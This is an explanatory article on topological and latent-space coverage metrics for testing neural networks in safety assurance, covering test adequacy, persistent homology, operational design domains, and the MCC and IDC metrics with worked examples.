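# Topological coverage metrics for testing neural networks in safety assurance

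## What test adequacy means, and the topology needed to measure it

A topological coverage metric measures how completely a set of tests fills the range of inputs that a neural network must handle. To compute one, a tester treats each test input as a point in a space, joins nearby points into a geometric structure, and looks for gaps in the structure where there are no tests. The metric takes the idea of coverage from software testing and measures it using topology, the study of properties of a shape that don't change when it is bent or stretched, such as its number of pieces and holes.

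The main use for such metrics would be in safety assurance. Developers who want to put a neural network into a car or an aircraft usually have to present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The stated use includes an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system has to work. For an automated car, these might include certain road types, speeds and kinds of weather. An ODD allows far more situations than anyone can test, so somebody has to judge test adequacy, which is whether a set of tests is sufficient for the claim it has to support.

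### Stopping rules and coverage

A program that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion, and a network that takes camera images has vastly more. Testers cannot try them all, so they need a rule for when to stop. *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) defined a test data adequacy criterion as a set of rules for deciding whether testers have done enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) observed that, without such a criterion, testing commonly stopped when the money or the time ran out.

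Zhu and colleagues defined test adequacy as a function of a program p, a specification s and a test set t. A stopping rule C(p, s, t) returns true or false. An adequacy measurement M(p, s, t) returns a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more adequate testing. Any measurement becomes a stopping rule once somebody picks a threshold r and declares the tests adequate when M(p, s, t) ≥ r. The formula does not fix r, so whoever sets it has to justify it on other grounds, and the same holds for every coverage percentage in a safety document.

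In the 1970s Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion that would guarantee that a program which passed an adequate test set contained no errors. They required the criterion to be reliable, meaning that a program would pass either all or none of the test sets that met it, and valid, meaning that for every error, some test set that met it could reveal the error. Researchers soon found that no computable criterion has both properties, and turned to practical approximations. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the exact relation between meeting a given criterion and the software being correct remained unclear.

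Most of those approximations are coverage metrics. A coverage metric measures how much of a stated set of things the tests exercise, such as lines of code, requirements, neurons or regions of the input space. A pass rate does not measure this. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives the right answer on all of 1,000 test images, and every image shows a street in daylight. The pass rate is 100%. If the ODD includes driving at night, the tests cover none of that part of it, and passing more daytime tests would not change this.

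A test set can also reach full coverage while the program fails every test. In the definition that Zhu and colleagues use, adequacy does not depend on whether the outputs were correct. In their teaching slides, Pezzè and Young (2007) instead define a test suite as satisfying a criterion only if every test passes and the tests together meet every obligation. Their definition suits conventional programs, where a failed test usually means a bug to fix before release. A neural network almost never gets every input right, so it makes more sense to report its pass rate and coverage separately.

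### Requirements, code structure and learned behaviour

Developers of safety-critical software write tests from the requirements, run them, and then measure which parts of the code the tests reached. Le, Correnson and colleagues explain in *Verification Coverage for Combining Test and Proof* that engineers who follow DO-178C, the current guidance for airborne software, have to assess coverage of both the specification and the code. Coverage of the code is called structural coverage. Its simplest measure is statement coverage, the percentage of statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage counts the control transfers taken, such as both outcomes of each "if".

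The most demanding measure in common use is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). It requires tests in which each condition inside a decision changes the outcome on its own. For example, a warning might sound when an aircraft is low and its landing gear is up. Three tests are enough: low with gear up (warning), high with gear up (no warning), and low with gear down (no warning). Comparing the first test with each of the others isolates the effect of one condition. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, requires MC/DC only for Level A software, its most critical category, according to Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. They wrote that nobody had managed to define objective test measures of software quality, and that any conclusion about quality is risky unless every possible input is tested. They explained that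 the industry therefore relies on structural coverage as one measure of how complete the testing is.

Measuring code coverage is useful because a gap can reveal a problem in the requirements, the code or the tests. Ashmore and Banks (2021) explain this in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, a presentation from the British defence research laboratory Dstl. If every requirements-based test passes but some of the code never ran, that code may do something correct and useful for which nobody wrote a requirement, it may do something nobody needs, or the test set may lack a case. Ashmore and Banks add that even full coverage with every test passing does not guarantee code without errors.

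This reasoning fails for neural networks. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function called an activation function. A typical program does this in loops over layers and neurons, which run in much the same way whatever the input is. Processing a single photograph can therefore execute nearly every line and bring statement coverage close to 100%, where it stays in later tests. But the behaviour that matters, such as which shapes the network counts as a pedestrian, depends on weights that are set by training rather than written in the code.

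Ashmore and Banks name four conditions that make coverage work for conventional software: the requirements are complete, developers can break them down into units small enough to code, behaviour follows closely from code structure, and tools can measure coverage efficiently. They conclude that none of the four holds for neural networks. The first is perhaps the hardest to meet, because people use neural networks for problems where nobody can write a complete, checkable list of requirements.

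Neuron coverage, the first attempted replacement, is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. It began with the testing tool DeepXplore and was designed as a counterpart of statement coverage (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*).

Neuron coverage depends heavily on the threshold. Usman and colleagues ran the same 10,000 standard test images of handwritten digits through LeNet-1, a small image classifier, and found neuron coverage of 100% at a threshold of 0, about 31% at 0.5 and about 24% at 0.75. They also point to a deeper problem, which is that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and only the output values differ from one behaviour to another. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 2023)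 cites studies that found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the number of faults found on natural inputs.

Another approach, input-space coverage, measures the test inputs rather than the network's neurons. The same tests therefore get the same score for any network, and a developer can retrain the network without measuring coverage again. The drawback is that an excellent network and a useless one also get the same score. In the classification of Zhu and colleagues, input-space coverage is an interface-based criterion because it uses only the type and range of the inputs, but it becomes specification-based once requirements define which regions matter. Topological coverage is a form of input-space coverage in which the tester builds a structure on the test points and uses its connected pieces and holes to judge how well the points cover the space.

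### Points, distances and complexes

Suppose each test of a vision system has two settings, brightness and rain, both scaled from 0 to 1. Each test is then a point in a square. A finite set of points has no shape of its own beyond a scatter of dots. *An introduction to Topological Data Analysis* (Chazal and Michel, 2017) describes the standard remedy, which is to connect points that lie close together.

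Calling two tests "close" requires a way to measure the distance between them. A distance must be zero only between a point and itself, be the same in both directions, and never be longer than a detour through a third point. Straight-line (Euclidean) distance meets these conditions, as do many others. The choice of distance can determine which features appear at all. For example, if the tester rescaled rain to run from 0 to 10, two tests that had been neighbours might no longer be.

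The ball of radius r around a test is the set of all inputs within distance r of it. In a space with two settings, the ball is a disc. An input counts as covered if it lies within a distance called the covering radius of some test, so when r is the covering radius, the balls together form the covered region. This region contains infinitely many points, which a computer cannot easily store, so topologists replace it with a simplicial complex. A simplicial complex is a structure of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts that includes the edges and corners of every triangle in it.

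There are two common ways to build one.

- The Čech complex at radius r joins a group of points whenever the balls of radius r around them share a common point. Two overlapping balls give an edge, and three balls with a point in common give a filled triangle.
- The Vietoris–Rips complex, or Rips complex for short, joins every group of points whose pairwise distances are at most a threshold α. If three points are all within α of one another, the triangle between them counts as filled.

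In Euclidean space, two balls of radius r meet exactly when their centres are at most 2r apart, so the Čech complex at radius r and the Rips complex at threshold 2r have the same edges, but they can have different triangles. For example, suppose three tests lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. At radius 0.55, each pair of balls overlaps, but no ball reaches the triangle's centre, which is about 0.577 from each corner. The Čech complex correctly leaves the triangle unfilled, while the Rips complex at threshold 1.1 fills it and so doesn't show the small gap.

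The nerve theorem explains why the Čech complex gets this right. For balls in Euclidean space, Chazal and Michel state that the Čech complex is homotopy equivalent to the union of the balls, which means roughly that one can deform into the other without tearing or gluing. The two therefore have the same number of pieces and the same holes. The Rips complex has no such guarantee, but it can be built from pairwise distances alone. Its errors are limited because the Čech complex at radius α contains the Rips complex at threshold α and lies inside the Rips complex at threshold 2α.

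The Betti numbers of a complex count its holes in each dimension. The first, β₀, is the number of connected pieces; β₁ is the number of independent loops around holes; β₂ is the number of enclosed voids, like the inside of a hollow ball. To define β₁ exactly, a cycle is a chain of edges without loose ends, and a boundary is a cycle that forms the rim of some set of filled triangles. Holes correspond to cycles that are not boundaries, and β₁ is the number of independent cycles that remain when boundaries are treated as zero. The same definition works in higher dimensions, with triangles in place of edges and solid tetrahedra in place of triangles. The survey *Higher-Order Networks Representation and Learning* (2024) describes how Ghrist and Muhammad applied this idea to a different coverage problem, using cycles that are not boundaries to find areas that a network of physical sensors does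 not cover.

### Four tests at the corners of a square

The figures in this example are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results. Four tests A, B, C and D sit in that order around the corners of a square with sides of length 1, so the diagonals AC and BD have length √2, about 1.414. We build the Rips complex on these tests and increase the threshold from zero.

| Distance threshold | Edges | Filled triangles | β₀ (pieces) | β₁ (loops) |
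|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just under 1.414 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.414 and above | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

At scales below 1, no two tests are close enough to join, so the complex is four separate points. At 1, all four sides appear together. To show that they form a loop, we write the two ends of each edge as a sum, so that AB has ends A + B, and cancel anything that occurs twice. For the four sides, (A + B) + (B + C) + (C + D) + (D + A) = 0 because every corner occurs twice, so the sides form a cycle. There are no triangles yet, so this cycle cannot be a boundary, and therefore β₁ = 1.

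At a threshold of about 1.414, the diagonals join. All six pairs of tests are now within the threshold, so the Rips rule fills every triangle. The boundary of triangle ABC is AB + BC + AC, and the boundary of ACD is AC + CD + DA. In their sum, the shared diagonal AC cancels, leaving the old loop, AB + BC + CD + DA. The loop is now the boundary of two filled triangles, so β₁ drops to 0. In this case the Čech complex changes in the same way at half the scale. Its loop appears at radius 0.5 and disappears at about 0.707, when the four balls meet in the centre of the square.

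Betti numbers at a single threshold can change even when the tests hardly do. If D moves outward by a hundredth, the side DA has length 1.01 and CD becomes very slightly longer than 1. At a threshold of exactly 1, D is no longer connected to any other point, so the count changes from one piece with a loop to two pieces with no loop. *Neural Persistence* (2018), a paper that applies topology to the weights of neural networks, gives this kind of coarseness and instability as the reason researchers developed persistent homology.

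As the distance threshold grows, it produces a sequence of complexes, each containing the one before. Persistent homology records each piece or hole in this sequence as a pair of numbers, the scale at which it appears and the scale at which it disappears. For the square, the loop's pair is (1, 1.414). The four pieces all appear at 0, and three disappear at 1, when they merge into the fourth, which never disappears. After the small shift in D, the loop's pair is (1.01, 1.414), almost the same as before. A tester who reads the whole record doesn't have to guess the right threshold, but a claim about coverage at a particular radius still requires someone to choose that radius.

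### Holes, gaps and faults

In topology, a hole is a gap that the structure surrounds, so an untested area with no ring of tests around it is not a hole, however large it is.

The square shows that β₁ can rise even as coverage greatly improves. With a covering radius of 0.4, the four balls are separate and leave almost exactly half of the square untested, yet β₁ is 0. With a radius of 0.6, the balls overlap along the sides and leave a small uncovered patch in the middle, about 5% of the area, so β₁ is 1. A report of "no holes" therefore means little without β₀, the covering radius, and some account of what happens at the edge of the domain. The dimension also matters. With three settings instead of two, a loop of tests only encircles a gap, as a ring does, and a pocket of untested inputs enclosed on every side shows up in β₂.

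Nor does a hole in the data have to be a fault in the network. Three things can be true of it.

A hole in the test data may lie outside the domain. For example, the recorded positions of cars on a roundabout form a ring around the central island. The hole is real and stable, but testers don't need to fill it because cars do not drive there. Testers can distinguish a hole like this from a neglected part of the domain only by using the operational design domain (ODD) and the requirements.

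A hole in the test set may lie inside the domain, in a region where the network works well. The hole shows that the region has not been tested. We can't determine from the positions of the test points whether the network fails there, because that depends on its weights.

Faults may also lie inside the covered region, where homology does not reveal them. A network can give the right answer at two neighbouring tests and a wrong one at an input between them. How much a passed test implies about nearby inputs depends on how sharply the network's output can change over the distance between them. For example, with a covering radius of 0.71, four tests at the corners of the unit square cover every input in it, but they support a claim about the middle only if there is reason to believe that success at a corner carries over that far.

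Few studies apply this mathematics to testing neural networks. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) sorts a large literature into four groups, covering networks' structure, their input and output spaces, their internal activations and their training. None of the groups is devoted to test adequacy. *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* makes a related proposal, to supplement checks at single points with checks over volumes of input space. Two other papers address coverage directly. *Coupling algebraic topology theory, formal methods and safety requirements* (Adjed, Mziou-Sallami and colleagues, 2022) proposes a coverage metric that combines topology with formal methods, techniques for mathematically proving properties of software. *ML Model Coverage Assessment by Topological Data Analysis Exploration* (Fakhouri, Adjed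 and colleagues, 2024) assesses a dataset and a classifier together and looks for regions where the data are thin. Both add the network, or proofs about it, to a measure that would otherwise concern only the inputs. Both also raise the question, left open by the example of the square's four corners, of when a well-covered space counts as adequate testing.

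## Defining the domain, the requirements and the distance between tests

Before testers can look for gaps, they have to decide which inputs the tests should cover and how to measure the distance between two tests. Both were obvious in the example of the square, where every point was a possible input and distance meant straight-line distance. Developers of a real system start with a written description of its operating conditions and a list of requirements, and have to translate both into regions with boundaries and units.

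### From a requirement to a region of inputs

Most functional requirements combine a precondition, which defines a set of inputs, with a postcondition, which is a property the output must have for every input in that set. *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for generating tests from requirements, gives the example of a driving network that must not accelerate when another vehicle is in front, in the same lane and within 10 metres.

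Let D be the domain, p the precondition, q the postcondition and N(x) the network's output for input x. The requirement region is R = {x in D : p(x) is true}, and the network meets the requirement if q(N(x)) is true for every x in R. In the driving example, q is the condition that the acceleration is zero or negative.

Mozumder and colleagues based this requirement on the Virginia driving code's ban on following too closely. They made the precondition narrower than the law, because 10 metres is shorter than any usual safe following distance, and the postcondition weaker, because the network doesn't have to brake. Any violation of the requirement is therefore a violation of the law, but a network could meet the requirement everywhere in R and still follow too closely at 15 metres on a fast road. Even full coverage of R therefore supports only the claim that the network meets the requirement,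 not that it obeys the law.

Writing requirements as regions also shows where they overlap. Another of the 23 requirements is that the network should accelerate at a green light if no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Without that condition, a car waiting behind another at a green light would be required both to accelerate and not to accelerate. Where two regions overlap and the requirements are compatible, a single test can count towards both.

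It is often hard to tell whether an input belongs to a region. In a simulator, the tester sets the distance to the next vehicle, but a camera image of 900 by 256 pixels doesn't come with that number. Nobody has a workable formula over pixel values for "in the same lane" either, because lane markings, curves and lighting vary so much. Mozumder and colleagues instead label each image with terms from a fixed glossary. For driving images, they extract the terms from a scene graph, which lists the vehicles and lanes in the picture and how they relate to each other. Labelling errors put tests in the wrong region, which limits the accuracy of the region's coverage figure.

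### Coverage by region, and what to leave out

Suppose a tester divides a domain into 1,000 equal cells, of which 10 make up a requirement region. Tests that fill every cell except those 10 cover 99% of the domain and none of the region. Regions this small are realistic, as in the tests by Mozumder and colleagues on handwritten digits and faces, which used pairs of features that occur together in fewer than about 1% of the images. Testers therefore need to calculate coverage separately for each requirement region, using only that region's cells.

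The coverage figure for the whole domain is still necessary because the requirements seldom apply to all of it. The system has to behave sensibly where no requirement applies, and tests there may reveal a missing requirement.

Both figures depend on which combinations of conditions the tester counts as part of the domain. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, mention a car that cannot be in gear unless the key is in the ignition. If such impossible combinations are counted, no test set can reach 100%. Testers may also want to exclude combinations that are possible but harmless or very rare. A physical or logical argument can show that a combination is impossible, but calling it harmless requires an analysis of what the system might do under those conditions, and calling it rare requires an estimate of its probability. If a report removes all three kinds from the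 denominator without distinguishing them, the coverage figure is hard to judge.

### A collision-avoidance example

Aviation has some of the most detailed work on this problem, partly because the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for evidence that data cover the ODD. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which engineers first check that the data are representative, meaning that their distribution reflects the ODD, and then that they are complete, meaning that every relevant combination of parameters appears. The paper justifies this order by arguing that adding data to correct the distribution changes the mix of combinations and so invalidates any earlier completeness check. This is only partly convincing, because adding data cannot remove a combination that already appears. Unless the engineers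 also removed data, an earlier check would at worst understate the coverage.

Aviation researchers worked through a completeness check on VerticalCAS, a research system that advises an aircraft to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. Its inputs are the difference in altitude, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the time until their closest approach, and the previous advice.

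The researchers divided the range of each parameter into intervals, or bins. In their method, bins should be narrower where a parameter has more influence on safety, which they call its criticality. For the demonstration, they assumed criticality was constant along each range, so each parameter had bins of equal width, such as one second for the time remaining. Multiplying the parameters' bin counts together gave 55,296,000 combinations.

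To reduce this number, they gave two of the parameters a single bin each. One was the previous advisory, which can take nine values. It keeps the system's advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. The other was the intruder's vertical speed, which did not vary because the intruder always flew level in their scenarios. This divided the total by 288, leaving 192,000 combinations. However, a combination now counts as covered even if the tests tried only one of the nine possible previous advisories, and the network's output can depend on that advisory.

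Two constraints then removed combinations that the researchers considered infeasible or not critical. The first uses the aircraft's maximum vertical speed, 3,200 feet per minute. A conflict means coming within 100 feet vertically, and the ODD extends to a difference of 1,500 feet, so with τ seconds left the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200 × τ/60) feet.

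With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart at that moment cannot come into conflict in time, so the first constraint excludes this combination. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole altitude range remains. The second constraint removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

| | Before constraints | After constraints |
|---|---|---|
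| Combinations | 192,000 | 76,416 |
| Combinations with at least one data point | 6,455 | 2,001 |
| Coverage | 3.36% | 2.62% |
| Combinations still empty | 185,545 | 74,415 |

The constraints removed 60% of all combinations, but coverage fell because they removed 69% of the filled ones (4,454 of 6,455). The low scores are not surprising, since nobody had designed the existing scenarios to cover the ODD. The list of empty combinations is more useful than the scores, because engineers can convert the combinations back into altitudes, speeds and times for new scenarios.

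The altitude limit is better supported than the exclusion of encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart. The limit follows from physics, as long as the intruder flies level and the speed limit holds. The excluded encounters do happen, but the researchers left them out because they judged them not to be critical. A faulty network could make one critical. If the aircraft is below the intruder and descending, wrong advice to climb would turn it back towards the intruder. A tester looking for wrong advice would therefore have good reason to keep these encounters.

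A bin counts as covered once a single scenario falls into it. The coverage percentage would be the same whether the 74,415 empty combinations were scattered across the domain or formed one large gap.

The count also does not reflect how likely each combination is, so testers may spend much of their effort on conditions that almost never occur. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) makes the related criticism that criteria combining network structure with combinations of values do not account for the statistical nature of AI.

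Some measures of spread use the positions of tests. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes several, including discrepancy, which compares how densely the tests fill different parts of the space, and a measure that adds up the distances between all pairs of tests. A high total does not guarantee good coverage, because on a single axis the total is highest when half the tests sit at each end and none are in the middle.

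### Three spaces for measuring distance

Topological coverage also depends on how testers measure the distance between tests, because two tests can be close together in one space and far apart in another. Testers can compare tests by their named operating parameters, by their raw inputs, such as pixels, or by their positions in a latent space, a lower-dimensional space of features learned from data.

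When engineers define the space by **named operating parameters**, such as range or light level, a small distance between two tests means that their conditions are similar in those parameters. Gaps are easy to interpret, and a tester can usually design a test to fill one. The space leaves out everything the engineers didn't name, such as dirt on the lens or the colour of a pedestrian's coat, so two tests can have identical coordinates and produce very different images.

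The units also affect which tests are nearest to each other. Suppose the domain extends from 0 to 100 metres on one axis and from 0 to 1,000 lux of illumination on the other. Test P is at 50 metres and 500 lux, Q at 90 metres and 510 lux, and S at 52 metres and 600 lux. In the original units, the distance from P to Q is about 41 and from P to S about 100, so Q is nearer to P. Scaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 changes these distances to about 0.40 and 0.10, so S is nearer.

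Scaling every axis from 0 to 1 is a common solution, but it gives a 10-metre difference the same weight as a 100-lux difference. It also makes the distance between tests depend on the limits of the ODD. If the developers later extended the range to 200 metres, the gap between P and Q would shrink from 0.40 to 0.20, although neither test had changed. A logarithmic scale may suit illumination better, since going from 1 to 10 lux probably affects a camera more than going from 901 to 910.

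**Raw inputs.** Distance in pixel space measures how much the pixel values differ in total, which may have nothing to do with what the picture shows. In a greyscale image of 900 by 256 pixels with values from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel by 0.05 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 24. Removing a distant pedestrian who fills 300 pixels, each differing from the background by 0.5, moves it only about 8.7.

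Pixel space keeps every detail of the input but does not capture what the image means. It is also far too large to cover. Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl point out in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* that testers cannot cover the combinations of values over the 65,536 pixels of a 256 by 256 image. Almost all such combinations would look like noise. Rescaling also affects the distances between images. If a tester multiplied the blue values of colour images by ten, pictures with similar skies would become neighbours almost regardless of what was on the road.

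**Learned latent space.** Two inputs are close in a latent space when an encoder, a network trained to summarise inputs, gives them similar summaries. Byun and colleagues assume that inputs close in this space are also close in meaning. This is more plausible than assuming the same of pixels, but it depends on what information the encoder learned to keep. For their experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Dola and colleagues shrank the images from 224 by 224 pixels to 32 by 32 before training the encoder. Small details therefore could not affect the coverage score, even though they were present in the images given to the classifiers under test.

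Latent axes have no physical units, so nothing outside the model shows how they should be scaled relative to one another. Stretching one axis can change which tests are neighbours and which tests a ball of fixed radius covers. But bins that each hold an equal share of the training data stretch with the axis, so every test stays in its bin. Rotating the axes can move tests into different bins, but it leaves the distances between tests unchanged.

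Two tests can differ in their named parameters but contain the same image. This happens in dSprites, one of the datasets that Dola and colleagues used, which contains simple white shapes that vary in shape, size, orientation and position. Turning a square by 90 degrees changes its orientation parameter but not its image. A count based on named parameters would include the turned square as a new test, although an image classifier would receive the same input as before.

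### Manifold Combination Coverage

Two metrics from 2020 to 2023 first showed how to measure coverage in a latent space. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder that turns an input into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the list. For an input x with encoding z, training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces x well. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution q departs from a standard normal distribution p, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This penalty keeps the encodings close together around zero, so points between two encoded images also tend to decode into plausible images. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each latent dimension, and both metrics use only the mean.

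Manifold Combination Coverage (MCC) divides each of d latent dimensions into k sections and counts how many of the k^d combinations the tests reach. If e(x) is the encoding of x and b assigns an encoding to its combination of sections, a test set A has coverage

MCC(A) = |{b(e(x)) : x in A}| / k^d.

A manifold here is the lower-dimensional surface, within the space of all possible inputs, on which realistic inputs are thought to lie. Byun and colleagues divide each dimension of the manifold into sections that hold equal shares of the training data. In an illustration with two dimensions of ten sections each, a test set of 45 handwritten digits filled 34 of the 100 combinations. The test set deliberately contained no 2s or 6s, and these digits appeared when the decoder turned some of the empty combinations back into images.

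Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, introduced the metric in an experiment that divided each of eight latent dimensions into three sections, giving 6,561 combinations. They found that EMNIST, a large set of handwritten digits, covered 83.6% of the combinations as a whole, while single digits covered between 14.1% (for 1s) and 29.9% (for 4s). Neuron coverage was between 73.3% and 73.5% for every digit and for the whole set, so it could not be used to distinguish a test set of only 1s from one with all ten digits.

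The scores for single digits do not show how well the tests covered each digit, because each score was a percentage of all 6,561 combinations, and most of those probably contain no images of a 1, for example. The ten scores add up to 214.6%, so images of about 2.6 different digits, on average, reached each filled combination. A tester could therefore count a combination as covered because of an 8 while the 3s that belong there are missing. This is another reason to label tests by requirement and report coverage for each region.

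Byun and colleagues later compared MCC with several neuron-based metrics, using nine networks for digit recognition, object recognition and steering. They built test sets of up to 10,000 images by searching a large pool and keeping each image that increased coverage. With seven latent dimensions and five sections each, there are 78,125 combinations, so 10,000 tests could cover at most 12.8% of them. With six sections each, the limit falls to 3.6%. At this scale, MCC is more useful for choosing varied tests than for deciding when to stop testing.

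One of the outcomes measured was semantic balance, which is how closely the mix of labels in a test set matches the training data, where 1 is a perfect match. On the steering task, the coarser version of MCC scored about 0.80, compared with 0.64 for random selection and at most 0.76 for the neuron-based metrics. On the other two tasks, random selection already scored about 0.98, and MCC did no better. How well any of the metrics worked varied a great deal with the dataset, the network and the settings.

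### Input Distribution Coverage

Dola and colleagues argued that MCC counted unrealistic inputs, included latent dimensions that carried no information and combinations that realistic inputs never reach, and had too many combinations to be practical. They proposed Input Distribution Coverage (IDC) as an alternative.

1. A detector removes test inputs that look unlike the training data. This matters because an encoder will assign a position to any input, even a blank image.
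2. The encoder of a VAE converts each remaining input into a point in the latent space.
3. The tester drops noise dimensions, in which the encoder gives almost the same value to every input. Dola and colleagues dropped dimensions whose average KL divergence was below 0.01.
4. The tester chooses a target density, such as 0.9999, and discards points outside the thinnest shell around the origin that contains this share of the normal distribution. The region is a shell because, in many dimensions, few points of a normal distribution lie near the centre.
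5. The tester divides each remaining dimension into intervals that are equally probable under the normal distribution.
6. Instead of counting complete combinations, the metric looks at t dimensions at a time and counts the combinations of intervals that the tests fill. It divides this by the number of combinations that have at least one point in the shell.

The worked example uses four images from dSprites. The detector removes one, which is entirely black. Five of the ten latent dimensions are noise, leaving five, each with four intervals. With t = 1, there are 20 intervals to fill. The three remaining images fill 11 of them, so coverage is 55%. Two more images, generated by the decoder, fill the other nine.

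Considering only t dimensions at a time greatly reduces the number of combinations to cover. With n dimensions of m intervals each, there are C(n, t) × m^t combinations before the shell rules any out, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions from n. For six dimensions, 20 intervals and t = 3, this gives 160,000 combinations, compared with 64 million for all six dimensions together. Each test fills 20 of the 160,000.

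Full t-way coverage means that the tests cover every t-dimensional projection of the space, but large regions of the space itself may still be empty. For example, three features with two values each make eight possible cells. The four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include all four combinations of values for every pair of features, so coverage with t = 2 is 100%, yet half of the cells are empty.

The main experiment tested whether IDC responds to the variety of tests or only to their number. Dola and colleagues used dSprites, where the true features are known. They compared the effect of adding images with a new feature value to that of adding about nine times as many images without one. The images with a new value raised coverage more in 585 of 750 comparisons. For example, a set with two size ranges had a median coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 images from a third size range raised it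 to 70.9%, while adding about 221,000 more images from the first two raised it only to 63.2%. The effect did not appear for orientation, which Dola and colleagues attribute to the symmetry of squares and ellipses.

They also compared IDC with six neuron-based metrics as they added images from three test generators. IDC responded significantly more to the added images than four of the metrics did, but not more than the other two. In a smaller experiment, they split the standard MNIST test digits into those leaning left and those leaning right. The two groups scored 36.3% and 32.8%, and the full set scored 59.3%, so leaving out one slant lowered the score.

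The percentage depends heavily on the settings. The number of intervals per dimension was set at 20 so that none of the standard test sets would exceed 80%. For the object-recognition dataset CIFAR-10, different VAEs left 11, 25 or 63 dimensions after noise was removed, and they gave different scores to the same images. An IDC score therefore means little unless it is reported with the VAE, the number of intervals, t and the target density. The target density needs particular scrutiny in safety work, since a value of 0.9999 excludes one part in 10,000 of the distribution just because it is rare.

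The computation time was manageable. Processing 10,000 images took about two to three hours, and the detector for unrealistic inputs accounted for more than 99% of that. For CIFAR-10, a faster detector cut the time from about three hours to 15 minutes.

### Later uses of latent space, and the problem of text

Much of the later work uses latent spaces to generate tests rather than to score existing ones. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) describes CIT4DNN, which applies combinatorial testing to the latent space of a VAE to produce varied inputs that reveal errors. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this approach spreads its tests over many combinations and leaves fewer for the areas where the network is uncertain. Spreading out the tests is a drawback for finding faults quickly,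 but a coverage claim needs it. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) groups CIT4DNN with RBT4DNN, the requirements-based method. Two of RBT4DNN's authors had also developed IDC.

The latent regions used by MCC and IDC are not connected to any written requirement. RBT4DNN addresses this limitation by selecting the training images that satisfy a requirement's precondition and using them to adapt an image generator, which produces new images for that precondition. Testers can obtain many inputs for a rare region and check the network's output for each against the postcondition. They still have to verify that the generated images satisfy the precondition, and producing many images does not show that they cover the region.

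*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) instead uses the last hidden layer of the network under test as the latent space. This space contains exactly the information the network bases its decision on, but it changes whenever developers retrain the network. It may also hide the faults testers are looking for. If the network cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a litter bin, the two may lie close together in this space, and a test with a bin will appear to cover the pedestrian.

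The domain and the distance between tests are harder to define for free text than for images. An ODD for a camera can set limits on speed, range and light, but users can type anything into a text box, and there is no agreed list of parameters whose limits would define the domain. There is also no agreed way to measure the distance between texts. "The treatment is now safe" and "The treatment is not safe" differ by one letter and have opposite meanings, while two paraphrases may share hardly any words. Text encoders provide distances, but a sentence's nearest neighbours can change with the encoder. Dola and colleagues evaluated IDC only on images and left text for later work.

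### A domain with two parameters

A small invented domain shows how these choices fit together. A camera system has to detect an object, and only the distance to the object and the illumination vary. Each is scaled from 0, the lowest value in the ODD, to 1, the highest. The domain is therefore a unit square, with distance on the horizontal axis and illumination on the vertical. Every combination of the two is possible, so none is excluded.

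Under Requirement B, the system must still report the object (the postcondition) when the scaled distance is at least 0.75 (the precondition). The precondition selects the strip along the right-hand side of the square, from the darkest conditions to the brightest. Testers need one coverage figure for the whole square and another for this strip.

Straight-line distance is the simplest measure. It treats a change across the whole range of distance as equal to a change across the whole range of illumination, and in a real project the tester would need evidence from the camera and the network to justify this. The tester also has to decide how to treat tests close to the boundary. A test at a distance of 0.74 may lie within the covering radius of inputs in the strip, but requirement B does not apply to the test itself. Its result therefore counts as evidence about B only if the tester also checks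 it against B's postcondition.

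## Finding untested regions with homology

Once the domain, the requirements and the distance are fixed, a tester can look for gaps by growing a ball around each test and tracking the holes that open and close between the balls.

1. The tester turns each test into a point in the chosen space and records the boundaries of the domain and of each requirement region.
2. Software builds a complex on the points over a range of radii.
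3. The software computes the persistent homology. A loop is open at a covering radius r if it appears at or before r and disappears after r.
4. The tester locates each open loop and checks whether the gap inside it belongs to the domain.
5. The tester adds tests in the gap and repeats the calculation.

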